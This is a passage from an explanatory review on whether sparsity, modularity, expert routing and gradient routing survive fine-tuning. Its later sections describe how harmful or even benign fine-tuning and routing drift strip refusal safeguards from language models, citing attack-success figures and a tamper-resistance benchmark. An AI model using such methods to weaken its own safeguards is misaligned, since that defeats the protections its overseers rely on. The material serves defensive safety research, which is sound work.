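Converting partway through training again worked best. The learning rate schedule was the same in every run, so a sudden drop in the rate can't explain this result, though it might explain the CIFAR-10 result.

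A network can also lose its convolutional structure completely and keep most of its performance. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) replace a network's parts one at a time with parts of a different design, training each new part to represent inputs as the old one did. They used this method to turn a convolutional network into one made of fully connected layers. Unconstrained fine-tuning doesn't train the network to match its old representations, so it preserves an old ability only as far as the new data support it or the weights stay close to their original values.

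## Do pruned weights stay at zero?

In a convolutional network rewritten as a dense one, the geometry of the image determines which weights are zero. Most other sparse networks get their zeros from pruning, which deletes the weights that seem to matter least, usually to save memory and computation. Unconstrained fine-tuning makes most of the pruned weights nonzero again, but how large they become and whether they can be pruned again without harm varies.

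The word "sparse" can describe a network's weights, neurons or activations. Its weights are sparse if most of them are zero, whatever the input. Its neurons are sparse if pruning has removed every connection into and out of some of them, and those neurons then stay at zero because of the symmetry described earlier. Its activations are sparse if most neurons output zero on any given input. Which neurons output zero may change with the input, and every weight may be nonzero.

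### Why a single zero regrows

Suppose a neuron receives the total input z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, where hⱼ is the activity of the sending neuron j. The gradient for one of these weights is

∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = δhⱼ,

where δ = ∂ℓ/∂z is the receiving neuron's error signal, the rate at which the loss rises with its input. A weight of zero doesn't make this product zero. If δ is 0.5 and hⱼ is 2, the gradient is 1, and one step of size 0.01 takes the weight from 0 to −0.01. A mask prevents this only because it multiplies the gradient by zero as well.

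Without a mask, a pruned weight stays at zero only if the error signal or the sending neuron's activity is zero on every example, or if the gradients happen to cancel. Weight decay doesn't keep it there, because its pull vanishes at zero. The constant pull toward zero that Neyshabur used to get local filters can, as long as it is stronger than the gradient.

With Adam, exact zeros disappear even faster. Its first step changes nearly every pruned weight by about the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00002, these weights become about 0.00002 or −0.00002. Counting exact zeros can't show whether a weight then keeps moving in one direction or moves randomly, although 1,000 steps of this size would take it to 0.02 in the first case and typically only about 0.0006 in the second.

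### Lifting the mask on purpose

Some researchers want the zeros to regrow. Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, trained networks in three stages. They first trained a dense network, then pruned its smallest weights and retrained the rest under a mask. Finally, they lifted the mask and trained every weight at about a tenth of the previous learning rate, with the pruned weights starting from zero. For image classifiers they pruned 30% of the weights in every layer except the first. These are the error rates on ImageNet:

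| Network | Original | Pruned and retrained | After lifting the mask | Original, trained longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.14% | 30.58% | 30.02% | 30.20% |
| VGG-16 | 31.50% | 28.19% | 27.19% | 29.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.43% | 30.15% | 29.17% | 30.04% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.01% | 23.55% | 22.89% | 23.58% |

Lifting the mask lowered the error every time. But for GoogLeNet, most of the gain over the original came from training longer, which is possible with any method. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of the three-stage method, because the networks in the last column were trained at much lower learning rates than either of the later stages and so had less chance to improve. The method saves no computation, since the final network is as dense as the original and takes more training.

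Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPDF*, used sparsity to reduce the compute needed for pre-training. They deleted weights at random before pre-training, kept the mask fixed throughout it, and lifted the mask for fine-tuning. Their larger model used the GPT-3 design with 1.3 billion weights. The table reports BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches human-written text (higher is better), and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word (lower is better).

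| Weights deleted in pre-training | Restaurant descriptions (BLEU) | Text from data tables (BLEU) | News summaries (perplexity) | Reduction in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.10 | 47.71 | 8.28 | – |
| 50% | 67.98 | 47.10 | 9.21 | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 67.66 | 46.96 | 11.03 | 2.5 times |

The losses on the first two tasks were small, but perplexity on summaries rose by a third. The savings are also theoretical on most hardware, because ordinary graphics chips gain little from zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. Thangarasa and colleagues worked at Cerebras Systems, whose chips can skip individual zeros.

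They also fine-tuned a smaller model, with 125 million weights, both with and without the mask. On one task, the model with 75% of its weights deleted scored 1.48 points below its dense counterpart with the mask and 0.78 points below without it, so letting the deleted weights regrow improved the score. Someone who fine-tunes a sparse model for accuracy therefore has a reason to let the zeros change, even if the designer wanted to keep them.

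### Can the regrown weights be pruned again?

In the GoogLeNet layer that Han and colleagues plotted, the regrown weights spread out around zero while the other weights' distribution hardly changed. That suggests most of the regrown weights were still small, though the low learning rate in that stage may be part of the reason. In a speech recognition network, they pruned half the weights, let them regrow and then pruned a quarter. After retraining, the word error rate rose from 32.20% to 32.99% on one test and fell from 27.90% to 27.45% on another. The network could evidently tolerate the second round of pruning, but that round was milder than the first.

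Thangarasa and colleagues measured the angle between each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, which limits how much the pruned weights could have regrown. If the angle is θ, the regrown weights make up at most sin θ of the new matrix's length, because they were all exactly zero in the old matrix. The paper reports the angle as a cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, so a distance of 0.01 would mean that the regrown weights make up at most about 14% of the length. The sparse models moved further than the dense ones, mainly in the matrices that produce the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. Some of that movement may come from weights that were never pruned.

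Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021) made the most direct measurement in *AC/DC*, which turns repeated pruning and regrowth into a training method. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, alternating between five epochs with a mask and five without. At the start of each masked phase they kept only the largest weights. With 90% of the weights pruned, the final sparse network reached 75.0% accuracy, against 76.8% for ordinary dense training.

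The masks changed from one round to the next, though less so later in training. Peste and colleagues kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each mask, so some regrown weights must have become larger than weights the previous mask had kept. Pruning the smallest weights after unconstrained training will therefore give a sparse network, but not necessarily one with the original pattern, so a designer who needs the same connections has to save the mask.

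Peste and colleagues also counted the weights that were still exactly zero after a dense phase:

| Weights pruned | Still zero after dense training | Share of pruned weights that regrew |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2% | about 96% |
| 90% | 10.5% | about 88% |
| 95% | 22.0% | about 77% |
| 98% | 49.8% | about 49% |

They attribute the remaining zeros mostly to dead neurons and filters, which no longer receive gradients. Heavier pruning is more likely to cut off a whole neuron, which would explain why more zeros survive in the sparsest networks. On this explanation, the weights stay at zero because they have become useless, and pruned connections between working neurons regrow.

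All these networks were trained further after each pruning, so the remaining weights could compensate. Pruning at the end, with no retraining, is a harder test of whether the regrown weights matter.

### Adapters and pruned language models

Fine-tuning of large language models provides such a test. Many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. This isn't unconstrained fine-tuning, because W can't change, but it can destroy sparsity just as thoroughly. Consider a 2×2 matrix with two zeros:

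| | W | BA | W + BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 3.1, 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 2.2 |

In this example, the adapter is B = (0.1, 0.2) and A = (1, 1), and merging it into W leaves no zeros. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has only about 131,000 trainable numbers, but the product of its two matrices is generally nonzero in all 16.8 million entries. Keeping W and the adapter separate preserves the zeros in W but requires extra storage, and extra computation every time the model runs.

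Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023), in *PERP*, compared ways around this. The simplest is to train the adapter normally and apply the mask when merging it, which deletes everything the adapter put in place of the zeros. Their alternative, MaskLoRA, applies the mask throughout training, so the layer always computes with W + M ⊙ BA, where M is the mask and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Another version, ScaleLoRA, multiplies each weight by the matching entry of BA, and any multiple of zero is still zero. The table gives average accuracy on a set of standard language tasks after they pruned half the weights:

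| Model | Separate adapter | Mask only when merging | MaskLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 50.88% | 47.40% | 49.65% |
| OPT-30B | 52.65% | 50.86% | 52.97% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 56.14% | 55.98% | 55.67% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.21% | 58.56% | 59.44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65.33% | 64.17% | 64.84% |

Masking only at the end always lowered accuracy here, by between 0.2 and 3.5 percentage points. Across these models and two more regular pruning patterns, it did so in 14 of 15 comparisons. So the entries that replaced the zeros usually helped accuracy, but removing them rarely caused a severe drop. MaskLoRA usually did better because the adapter could never depend on entries that would later be removed, although it did slightly worse for LLaMA-2-7B.

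The main drawback of keeping the mask on is slower training. On a model with 2.7 billion weights, ordinary LoRA processed 5,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, ScaleLoRA 5,200 and a straightforward version of MaskLoRA 3,000. Optimising the code raised MaskLoRA's speed to 4,700, compared with 3,500 for full retraining.

*LoRS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory can be a problem too. SQFT, a masking method from 2024, needs about twice as much memory as LoRA because it stores the mask and the adapted weights until it has computed the gradients. SPP, from the same year, discards them and recomputes them later, which saves memory but takes much longer. LoRS also recomputes the weights, but it leaves the mask out of the gradient calculation so it can multiply the small matrices first. The model itself still uses the mask, so the pruned weights stay at zero.

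Hu and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3-8B after pruning it so that every group of four weights contained two zeros, a pattern that can speed up computation on some Nvidia chips. Average accuracy was 50.5% after pruning, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.2% with SQFT, 56.2% with SPP and 57.9% with LoRS. The original dense model scored 64.1%, so even LoRS recovered just over half of the accuracy lost to pruning. Some of LoRS's advantage over the other methods may come from its better starting values for the adapter.

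Masks have a practical advantage over most other constraints, because anyone can reconstruct the mask from the zeros in the published weights. A user can therefore keep the model sparse without the designer's help, but doesn't have to.

### Circuits that people can read

Sparsity can also make a network easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code, with so few connections that people could trace how the models did simple tasks. After every optimiser step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

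This is a hard constraint on how many connections remain, but not on which ones. The optimiser still computes a gradient for every weight, so a deleted connection returns if one step makes its weight larger than one the rule would otherwise have kept. The program also limited activations, typically keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it while all others were held at their average activity. They used 20 tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pre-training loss. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model used it.

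The circuit for closing strings works in two steps. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Its components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Other circuits were harder to interpret, and some neurons still took part in several unrelated tasks.

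In one case study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a neuron that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and traces that response to individual weights.

There seems to be no published test of whether such circuits stay readable after dense fine-tuning, but simple arithmetic suggests they may not. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 others can regrow for each one kept. If each reaches only 1% of the kept weight's size, their combined norm is about 32% of that weight's size, and if their effects all add up, their total effect can be about ten times as large. In a network with half its weights pruned, the same regrowth would amount to 1% on both measures. The sparsest models, which are the easiest to read, could therefore lose the most readability when the rule is lifted.

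A user could keep the model sparse by continuing to apply the rule during fine-tuning. But training could still replace one connection with another or give a neuron a new role, so someone would have to check the circuits again.

Few people are likely to face this choice soon, because sparse models need so much computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that theirs need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, and they doubt that the method can ever produce a frontier model. They have therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with extra layers that translate between the two, so that the sparse model can help explain the dense one. If someone fine-tunes the dense model afterwards, that explanation may no longer apply.

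### Do silent neurons stay silent?

Activation sparsity survives small changes better than weight sparsity does. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that input is −2, fine-tuning can change it by 0.1 in either direction and the output will still be exactly zero, whereas any change to a zero weight makes it nonzero. The ReLU also stays in place during fine-tuning because it is part of the program, although it doesn't force any particular neuron's input to stay negative.

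Recent models with ReLU-type activations are very sparse in this sense. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that squares the output of its ReLUs. The share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. In a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. These figures are for pre-training, and there seems to be no published comparison of the same ReLU model before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

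The closest evidence comes from changing the activation function. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that 94.8% of activations were zero in a model with about 1.5 billion weights trained with ReLU, and almost none were in one trained with SiLU, a smooth function that is rarely exactly zero. When the researchers switched the second model to ReLU for fine-tuning, 79.9% of its activations were zero, though its performance wasn't competitive. This suggests that ReLU itself causes much of the sparsity, so a model that had used ReLU all along probably wouldn't lose most of its sparsity in a short fine-tuning run.

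*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) compares models at different stages of training, but most of them use smooth activation functions, which rarely output exactly zero. It therefore measures how many small activations one can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. Pre-trained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all tolerated this kind of sparsity. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models produce zeros themselves.

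Sparsity is less certain to last if a penalty helped create it. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), the researchers penalised activations during pre-training, and sparsity settled after about 1,000 steps. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of the neurons never fired during a training step of about a million tokens. Fine-tuning without the penalty would remove the pressure that made them inactive, and new data could make them fire again.

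A model can also have a high share of silent neurons and still have to do most of its multiplications. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a model in which, after a switch to ReLU, 87.6% of the inputs to one large matrix in each feed-forward layer were zero. Most of its other matrices still received almost no zeros, so the model as a whole could skip only about 24% of its multiplications.

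A designer who wants speed only needs the share of silent neurons to stay high. That share is the wrong measure if the goal is for particular neurons to respond only to particular inputs, because fine-tuning can leave exactly 90% of a network's neurons silent on any given input, as before, while completely changing which 10% respond.

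## Do separate modules keep their separate functions?

Fine-tuning can leave a network's division into modules intact while the modules exchange or share their functions. Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish structural from functional modularity in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if each group does its own part of the work. A mask can enforce only structural modularity.

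### How separate do the modules have to be?

Béna and Goodman tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity, using a task that seems ideal for producing it. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons each, and each module saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

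They measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q. For two modules of equal size, it is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

where p is the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that exist. Q is 0 when every connection exists and 0.5 when none do. With p = 0.1, for example, about 62 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remain, and Q is about 0.41.

To measure functional modularity, they trained a separate classifier to read each digit from each module's activity. In a specialised network, only the module's own digit can be read this way. They also switched modules off and checked how similar a module's activity was for inputs that shared one digit.

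The modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, and all three measures rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This is less surprising given how little information the modules need to exchange to share their work completely. Identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, which 62 connections can easily carry.

Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one digit then helped to predict the other. Fine-tuning on data in which the modules' inputs are closely related might therefore weaken specialisation, although these networks all started from random weights.

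In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 models on problems made of 2 to 32 separate rules. In the simplest version, each example contained two inputs and the number of a rule, and each rule was a different weighted sum of the inputs. The modular networks had one module per rule, so perfect specialisation was possible. But when the networks had to learn which module to use, they left some modules almost unused and gave others several rules. This got worse with more rules. Networks in which the researchers assigned the right module to each rule usually performed best, so specialisation would usually have helped the others. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* also shows, in a theoretical setting, that a modular design doesn't guarantee that the modules specialise.

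These experiments show that training often fails to find a specialised arrangement, not that it destroys one that already exists. If a perfectly specialised network makes no errors on its training data, the gradient is zero, and more training on the same data changes nothing. But new data produce new errors, and an ordinary loss doesn't reward correcting them in the module the designer intended.

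Whether modules seem specialised can also depend on the test. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) compared image classifiers with four modules in one layer. It measured how much information the most active module gave about the image's class (at most about 1.39 for four modules). An ordinary network scored 0.036, and one with a penalty that concentrated its weights inside the modules scored 0.049. A network that kept only the most active module for each image, with an added objective that encouraged clear and balanced choices of module, scored 0.649.

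Switching off modules in a related experiment gave quite different results. In the network with concentrated weights, removing a module lowered accuracy by 37.4 percentage points on the classes for which it was usually the most active, and by 15.5 points on the others. That gap of about 22 points was twice as large as the gap in the competitive network (11 points) or the ordinary one (10.6 points). The gaps are hard to compare because the modules in the network with concentrated weights had divided the classes very unevenly. Still, a researcher who used only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion.

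### How fine-tuning changes the routing of tokens

Many large language models now use a modular design called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router is usually a matrix with one row per expert. Expert i's score is rᵢ·h, where rᵢ is its row and h is the vector that represents the token at that layer. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

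The number of experts and the value of k are hard constraints, so fine-tuning leaves the modular layout intact. But it can still change which experts a token goes to by changing either r or h. Suppose there are two experts with r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), and the layer uses only the one with the higher score. A token with h = (0.6, 0.5) goes to expert 1. If fine-tuning an earlier layer changes h to (0.5, 0.6), the token goes to expert 2, even though the router hasn't changed.

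Freezing the router doesn't stop the routing from changing. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, found that models fine-tuned with frozen routers still developed characteristic new patterns of expert use. The patterns were more pronounced when the researchers trained the attention layers, which help determine the router's input, than when they trained only the experts.

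Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, measured how much fine-tuning changes which experts a model uses. Moonlight-16B-A3B, a model with 16 billion weights, sends each token to 6 of 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. After ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 coding examples, each token kept an average of 48.2% of its original experts, so about three of the six had changed. Random routing would have kept 9%. Adding a penalty that kept the router's weights close to their original values raised the figure only to 48.6%, which is what we would expect if most of the change came from the layers before the router.

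Rerouting isn't necessarily harmful. Lee and colleagues' method nudges the router's scores towards the original model's during training, and it raised Moonlight's accuracy on coding tests from 28.3% to 41.4%. But the model trained this way kept only 48.1% of each token's original experts, so the improvement can't have come from keeping more of them. On another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary fine-tuning on code did slightly better than their method, averaging 64.1% against 63.1%.

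*RA-MoE* (2026) reports that during ordinary fine-tuning, the model routed a growing share of tokens to experts that the researchers had identified as relevant to the new task. Routing differences between English and other languages shrank only modestly.

An expert can also receive the same tokens as before but process them differently. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method called ExpertCondenser. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the routing significantly and ExpertCondenser barely changed it, but the experts' outputs changed more with ExpertCondenser. Stable routing is therefore weak evidence that the experts have kept their functions.

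### When rerouting removes a safeguard

In some mixture-of-experts models, refusing harmful requests depends heavily on a few experts. Earlier studies found that switching off those experts made the models less safe, even though the weights were unchanged. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines whether fine-tuning also makes models less safe by routing harmful requests to other experts.

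Researchers compared the router's distribution over the experts for each harmful request before and after fine-tuning. The routing drifted even when the training data were harmless instructions, and it drifted further when the data included harmful examples. Across three models, greater drift correlated with more unsafe answers. Both tend to increase during training, so this correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

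Kim and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift. They fine-tuned OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and then tested it on harmful requests. In the version with added training steps, they periodically trained the model to restore its original routing on 100 harmful instructions:

| Training method | Unsafe answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers with routing restored |
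|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters | 62% | 5% |
| All weights free | 58% | 2% |

The original model gave no unsafe answers. Restoring the routing didn't make the model worse at summarising when all the weights were free to change, and training took about 2% longer. The results were similar in larger models, including gpt-oss-20b. Training that model on 500 harmful examples raised its share of unsafe answers from 2% to 84%, and restoring the routing reduced it to 7%.

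Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to safety in these models, partly because their method worked even when training could change every expert. This is plausible, but the method may do more than redirect tokens. A router's scores depend on h, so the added steps can also push the earlier layers to represent harmful requests as they did originally. That could help the model refuse those requests no matter which experts it uses. A cleaner test would keep the fine-tuned weights and restore only the original choice of experts. The method also protects only models whose trainer chooses to use it.

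### Reserving weights for one subject

Instead of hoping that modules will specialise, a designer can control where each piece of training data has its effect. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients. During training, they replace a layer's values h with

m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(h),

where m is a mask chosen for each example and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The function stop(h) returns h but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The output is therefore the same for any mask, but only entries with m = 1 pass gradients back to the weights that produced them.

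They first used this to divide a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. The digits 0 to 4 could train only the top 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. A penalty also kept the numbers small. Afterwards, a new decoder trained on only the bottom 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blurry image every time. This separation is hard to achieve because a compression learned from only one group of digits normally works well for the other group too.

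The method can also capture unlabelled data. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single position in the list of numbers passed between layers. Related words, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that position, although the researchers hadn't routed them. The researchers could make the model write about California by adding to the value at that position.

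Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It could arise because the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activity, and so is that weight's effect on the output. One training step therefore changes a neuron's contribution in proportion to its activity squared. Suppose that, after training on labelled biology texts, a reserved neuron has an activity of 2 on biology, while an ordinary neuron has an activity of 0.1. A training step on an unlabelled biology text then changes the reserved neuron's contribution 400 times as much as the ordinary neuron's. The reserved neuron also helps the network predict the text, which leaves a smaller error for other neurons to correct.

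Absorption is incomplete, however, because ordinary neurons are far more numerous. If 64 reserved neurons each have an activity of 2 and 4,032 ordinary neurons each have an activity of 0.1, the sums of squared activity are 256 and about 40, so the ordinary neurons do about 14% of the learning.

### Deleting biology from a language model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for a subject they may want to remove, and treat three kinds of training text differently:

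| Training text | Change to ordinary training | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the reserved subject | Set the gradients of the general weights to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | Set the reserved weights to zero while processing the text | General only |
| Unlabelled | None | Both |

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. The general weights have already been trained to work without them on texts with other labels, so the rest of the model's knowledge stays mostly intact.

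Their largest test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, and used labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier to identify the biology articles. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

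Many articles on other subjects contain some biology, which the weak filter leaves in. At any level of general performance, the model with deleted weights was worse at predicting biology texts than either filtered model, as intended. But it needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other texts until the model predicted biology text as well as one trained on all of Wikipedia. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a fully trained model's internal representations of the unwanted subject.

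| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia data, or about 137 million tokens. The model with deleted weights needed about two-thirds that much biology text, which suggests that it had to relearn most of the subject. RMU's model needed less than a tenth, so much of its knowledge was probably still there.

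The small advantage over the weak filter is less meaningful, because the model with deleted weights was also slightly worse at other subjects, and a worse model may take longer to learn. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, so that the two were equally good at other subjects. In that comparison, the difference disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

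The symmetry that keeps dead neurons dead may help explain why the deletion lasts, and a similar argument applies to attention heads. The model then has to learn biology in its general weights, which it can do if fine-tuned on enough biology text.

### How much reaches the general weights?

To measure how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled. After deleting the reserved weights, they estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to be trained on to match the remaining model's Spanish. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish.

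One model with 64 million weights was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from every Spanish text that the filter misses.

Leakage fell consistently as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging for larger models. But the amount of training data grew with the models, and the number of reserved neurons stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. The largest model is also much smaller than current language models, which have billions of weights. Shilov and colleagues used simple architectures without expert modules and measured how well the models predicted text instead of testing any dangerous ability.

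### What if nobody deletes the reserved weights?

The relearning test measures how well deleted knowledge stays absent. It does not test whether the division between reserved and general weights holds if someone trains the model further before deleting the reserved weights. This matters because Shilov and colleagues suggest keeping two versions of a model, one with the reserved weights for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and one without them for everyone else. If a developer fine-tunes the complete version and then deletes the reserved weights, the deletion might no longer remove the knowledge they were meant to hold.

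The closest evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, who measured gradients at one point, in a trained bilingual model. They gave it Spanish and English texts without any masks and measured the norm of the gradients relative to the norm of the weights. The reserved weights received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, so absorption would continue at first. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so unmasked training on Spanish could change them about as much as training on English does.

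Shilov and colleagues point out that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size, and the low leakage suggests that these changes teach the general weights little Spanish. But that leakage was measured in training runs where labelled Spanish kept strengthening the reserved weights and labelled English kept the general weights independent of them, neither of which happens in unconstrained fine-tuning.

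The division could then fail in two ways. The general weights could store new knowledge of the reserved subject, which would remain after the reserved weights were deleted. They could also start to rely on the reserved weights, so that deleting the reserved weights would damage unrelated abilities. To test for both, researchers could fine-tune a complete model without masks, then delete the reserved weights and measure the model's knowledge of the subject and its general performance.

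A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the masks during fine-tuning. People who download the complete model have no reason to keep them, but by then the division has already failed as a safeguard, because the published weights still contain the knowledge the developer wanted to control.

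## Do safeguards trained into a language model survive later fine-tuning?

Most developers leave dangerous knowledge in their language models and train them to refuse requests for it. Refusal is a learned behaviour that no hard constraint enforces, and it depends on the same weights the model uses for everything else. Fine-tuning on another subject can therefore weaken refusal, even if the weights change only slightly.

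### Fine-tuning on harmless data

An early warning came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave two chat models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Then they fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets and repeated the test. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The share of answers with the worst score rose every time:

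| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training on a small set of harmful examples weakened the safeguards far more, raising the share to 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama-2. With the harmless data, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most, perhaps because the original safety training covered these topics less well.

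Newer models have the same weakness, but it depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on the Alpaca dataset had this effect on all eight models. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions usually left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which helped with 23 to 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests after training on maths.

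Most of these versions used LoRA adapters, but for two models the researchers also freed every weight and trained on the three datasets of general and coding instructions:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, original | With adapters | All weights free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% |

Unconstrained fine-tuning was clearly worse here, though the two methods also used different learning rates, which may account for part of the gap. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random seed changed, the result typically moved by about 5 percentage points and once by 26. A developer who has fine-tuned a model safely on some dataset therefore can't assume that the next run on the same data will be safe.

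### Deliberate tampering

Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident. To find out how far a determined person could weaken them, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the tamper resistance of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Each model was tested under nine kinds of change: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of training on harmful data, and one method that alters the model's internal values while it runs. On the paper's harmfulness scale of 0 to 1, a refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing answer that complies with the request scores close to 1.

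For each model and each kind of change, they searched for the most harmful version. They counted only versions that lost at most 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that started at 50% had to score at least 45%. Without this limit, the search can find models that agree to everything but are too incompetent to help much. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B found without it, for example, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

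Even with the cap, the worst case exceeded 0.74 in all 21 models. Five of these were variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had built to resist attacks or tampering. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious changes and 0.35 across the harmless ones. One variant, CRL, lowered the harmless average to 0.26 but left the malicious average at 0.85.

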